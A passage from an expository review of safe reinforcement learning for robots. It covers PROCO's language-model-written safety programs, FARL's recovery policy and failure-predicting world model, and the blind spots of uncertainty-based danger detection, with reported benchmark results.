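where $h$ is positive for a violation, $\hat T(s,a)$ contains the networks' different predictions, and a positive $Q$ means that a violation lies ahead. The first maximum inside the braces keeps the worst point along the path, and the second assumes the worst of the networks' predictions.

The program's extra caution helps because prediction errors build up with each step. A wider unsafe region is easier to reach from nearby states, so PROCO needs to predict only one step ahead in its main experiments.

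Xue and colleagues removed every unsafe sample from the data for 17 simulated tasks, then added PROCO to three existing methods. The table shows the averages, and lower costs are safer. A policy counted as safe if its average cost was 1 or less.

| Method | Reward alone | Cost alone | Safe tasks alone | Reward with PROCO | Cost with PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
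| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |

The safety improvement is large, but so is the loss of reward. FISOR lost more than 70% of its reward, and even plain imitation of the data had earned 0.36. On the four button-pressing tasks, the safer version of FISOR earned between −0.03 and 0.08, so it barely performed them. UNISafe lost much less performance in the block task, but it had recorded failures to learn from, and the task was of a different kind.

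A cost of 1 on this scale corresponds to 10 on the benchmark's original scale, so a "safe" policy could still break the rule. The policies trained without recorded violations, but the check on the program used 100 unsafe samples per task. Without any checking, the average cost with FISOR was 1.45 instead of 0.60.

### When the rule or the model is wrong

Those 100 samples exposed a problem in a task with a speed limit. The limit applied throughout each step, but the robot's sensors reported only the speed at the end. A program with a 5% safety margin missed two of the 100 unsafe samples and one with a 10% margin missed one, so the language model raised the margin to 15%. Even if a program flags all 100, its miss rate could still be as high as 3% under the zero-event formula. The formula also assumes that the samples are new to the program, but the language model had already revised the program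 in response to them.

The check can't find a hazard that neither the rule nor the unsafe samples include. If the rule mentions only obstacles, the program will classify a robot that blocks a fire exit as safe. PROCO also can't enforce a rule about something the sensors don't record, such as ice.

The quota for safe states can cause the opposite error. If a careful operator never came near a hazard, a program that flagged none of the recorded states might be correct, but PROCO would still require it to flag at least 10% of them.

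An inaccurate model can be just as harmful. When Xue and colleagues extended PROCO's model rollouts from one step to five, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 4.41, about the same as for plain imitation. Almost all of the increase came from the navigation tasks, whose dynamics are harder to learn, while the speed-limit tasks remained safe.

The PROCO paper also proves that, however inaccurate the model is, adding PROCO never causes a recorded state that the original method classified as infeasible to be classified as feasible. PROCO may still miss infeasible states that the original method missed. An inaccurate model can also make PROCO avoid safe states, which lowers the reward.

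### Gathering new evidence under protection

A robot can have good reason to avoid the shortcut without believing it is dangerous. Suppose the shortcut would save the delivery robot one minute per trip, and a crash would lose it 1,000 minutes. If the robot has one trip left, the shortcut is worth taking only if the chance that it always causes a crash is below about 0.1%. But if the robot has 10,000 trips left and one try would show whether the shortcut is safe, it is worth trying as long as that chance is below about 91%. A robot that always avoids unfamiliar routes would never learn whether the shortcut is safe. Both thresholds would be far lower if a crash could kill someone.

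*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents FARL, a method intended to make this kind of experimentation safer. FARL first trains three components on recorded data. A task policy learns from demonstrations of the job, a recovery policy learns from demonstrations of escaping near-failures, and a world model learns to predict failures from examples of them. The robot then continues learning by trial and error. Before each action, the world model predicts the next few steps, and the recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk is too high.

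In four simulated tasks, FARL had on average 43.6% fewer episodes with failures than the same learner without protection. A failure was an event that would need a person to intervene, such as breaking an object or knocking it out of reach. FARL still had between 879 and 3,393 failed episodes per task over a million training steps. Replacing its world model with a simpler safety critic nearly doubled the failures in a task with a rolling ball, from 879 to 1,687.

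On a real robot arm, FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on average over 50 training episodes per task. It finished with higher average returns than the unprotected learner in two of the three tasks, but it had started with higher returns in all three. In the ball task, for example, its return rose from 579 to 639, while the unprotected learner's rose from 513 to 616. The results varied so much that it is hard to tell whether protection slowed learning, but FARL didn't lose most of its performance as PROCO did.

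The method's main drawback is the data it needs. For each real task, a person spent 30 to 60 minutes steering the robot through demonstrations, including deliberately guiding it into the failures it was likely to encounter. That is reasonable for a robot pushing a block, but a hospital couldn't do the same with patients.

It also means that FARL is best at preventing failures that someone has already thought of. Its world model may predict that an unfamiliar action is safe, as UNISafe's did when the imagined car jumped out of danger, and FARL doesn't check how uncertain that prediction is. Adding UNISafe's check would help, but it would also block many of the experiments that could show whether unfamiliar actions are safe. FARL keeps the world model and recovery policy fixed while the task policy learns, so neither gets better at preventing a new kind of failure after it happens in training.

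### Dangers that look familiar

Measuring unfamiliarity doesn't help when a dangerous action appears often in the data and looks safe there. In the earlier two-corridor example, the log contained 20 safe trips along the back corridor, whose true crash rate was 10%. Networks trained on those trips would probably all predict another safe trip, so UNISafe would measure little disagreement among them. FAIL-Detect would rate a new trip as very similar to the successful ones, at least until the robot was about to crash.

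Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction for a familiar step can still be wrong, and that their separate networks may not reflect the world model's true uncertainty. Xu and colleagues found that their scores sometimes relied on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, instead of the camera images. A failure in which that information looked normal could therefore go unnoticed.

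An unrecorded cause can hide a danger in the same way. Both speeds are equally well represented in the log from the icy slope. The networks in an ensemble trained on it would all predict that driving fast is safer, unless they were built with different assumptions about hidden factors, as in the delphic method. A filter based on their disagreement would therefore not flag a policy of always driving fast.
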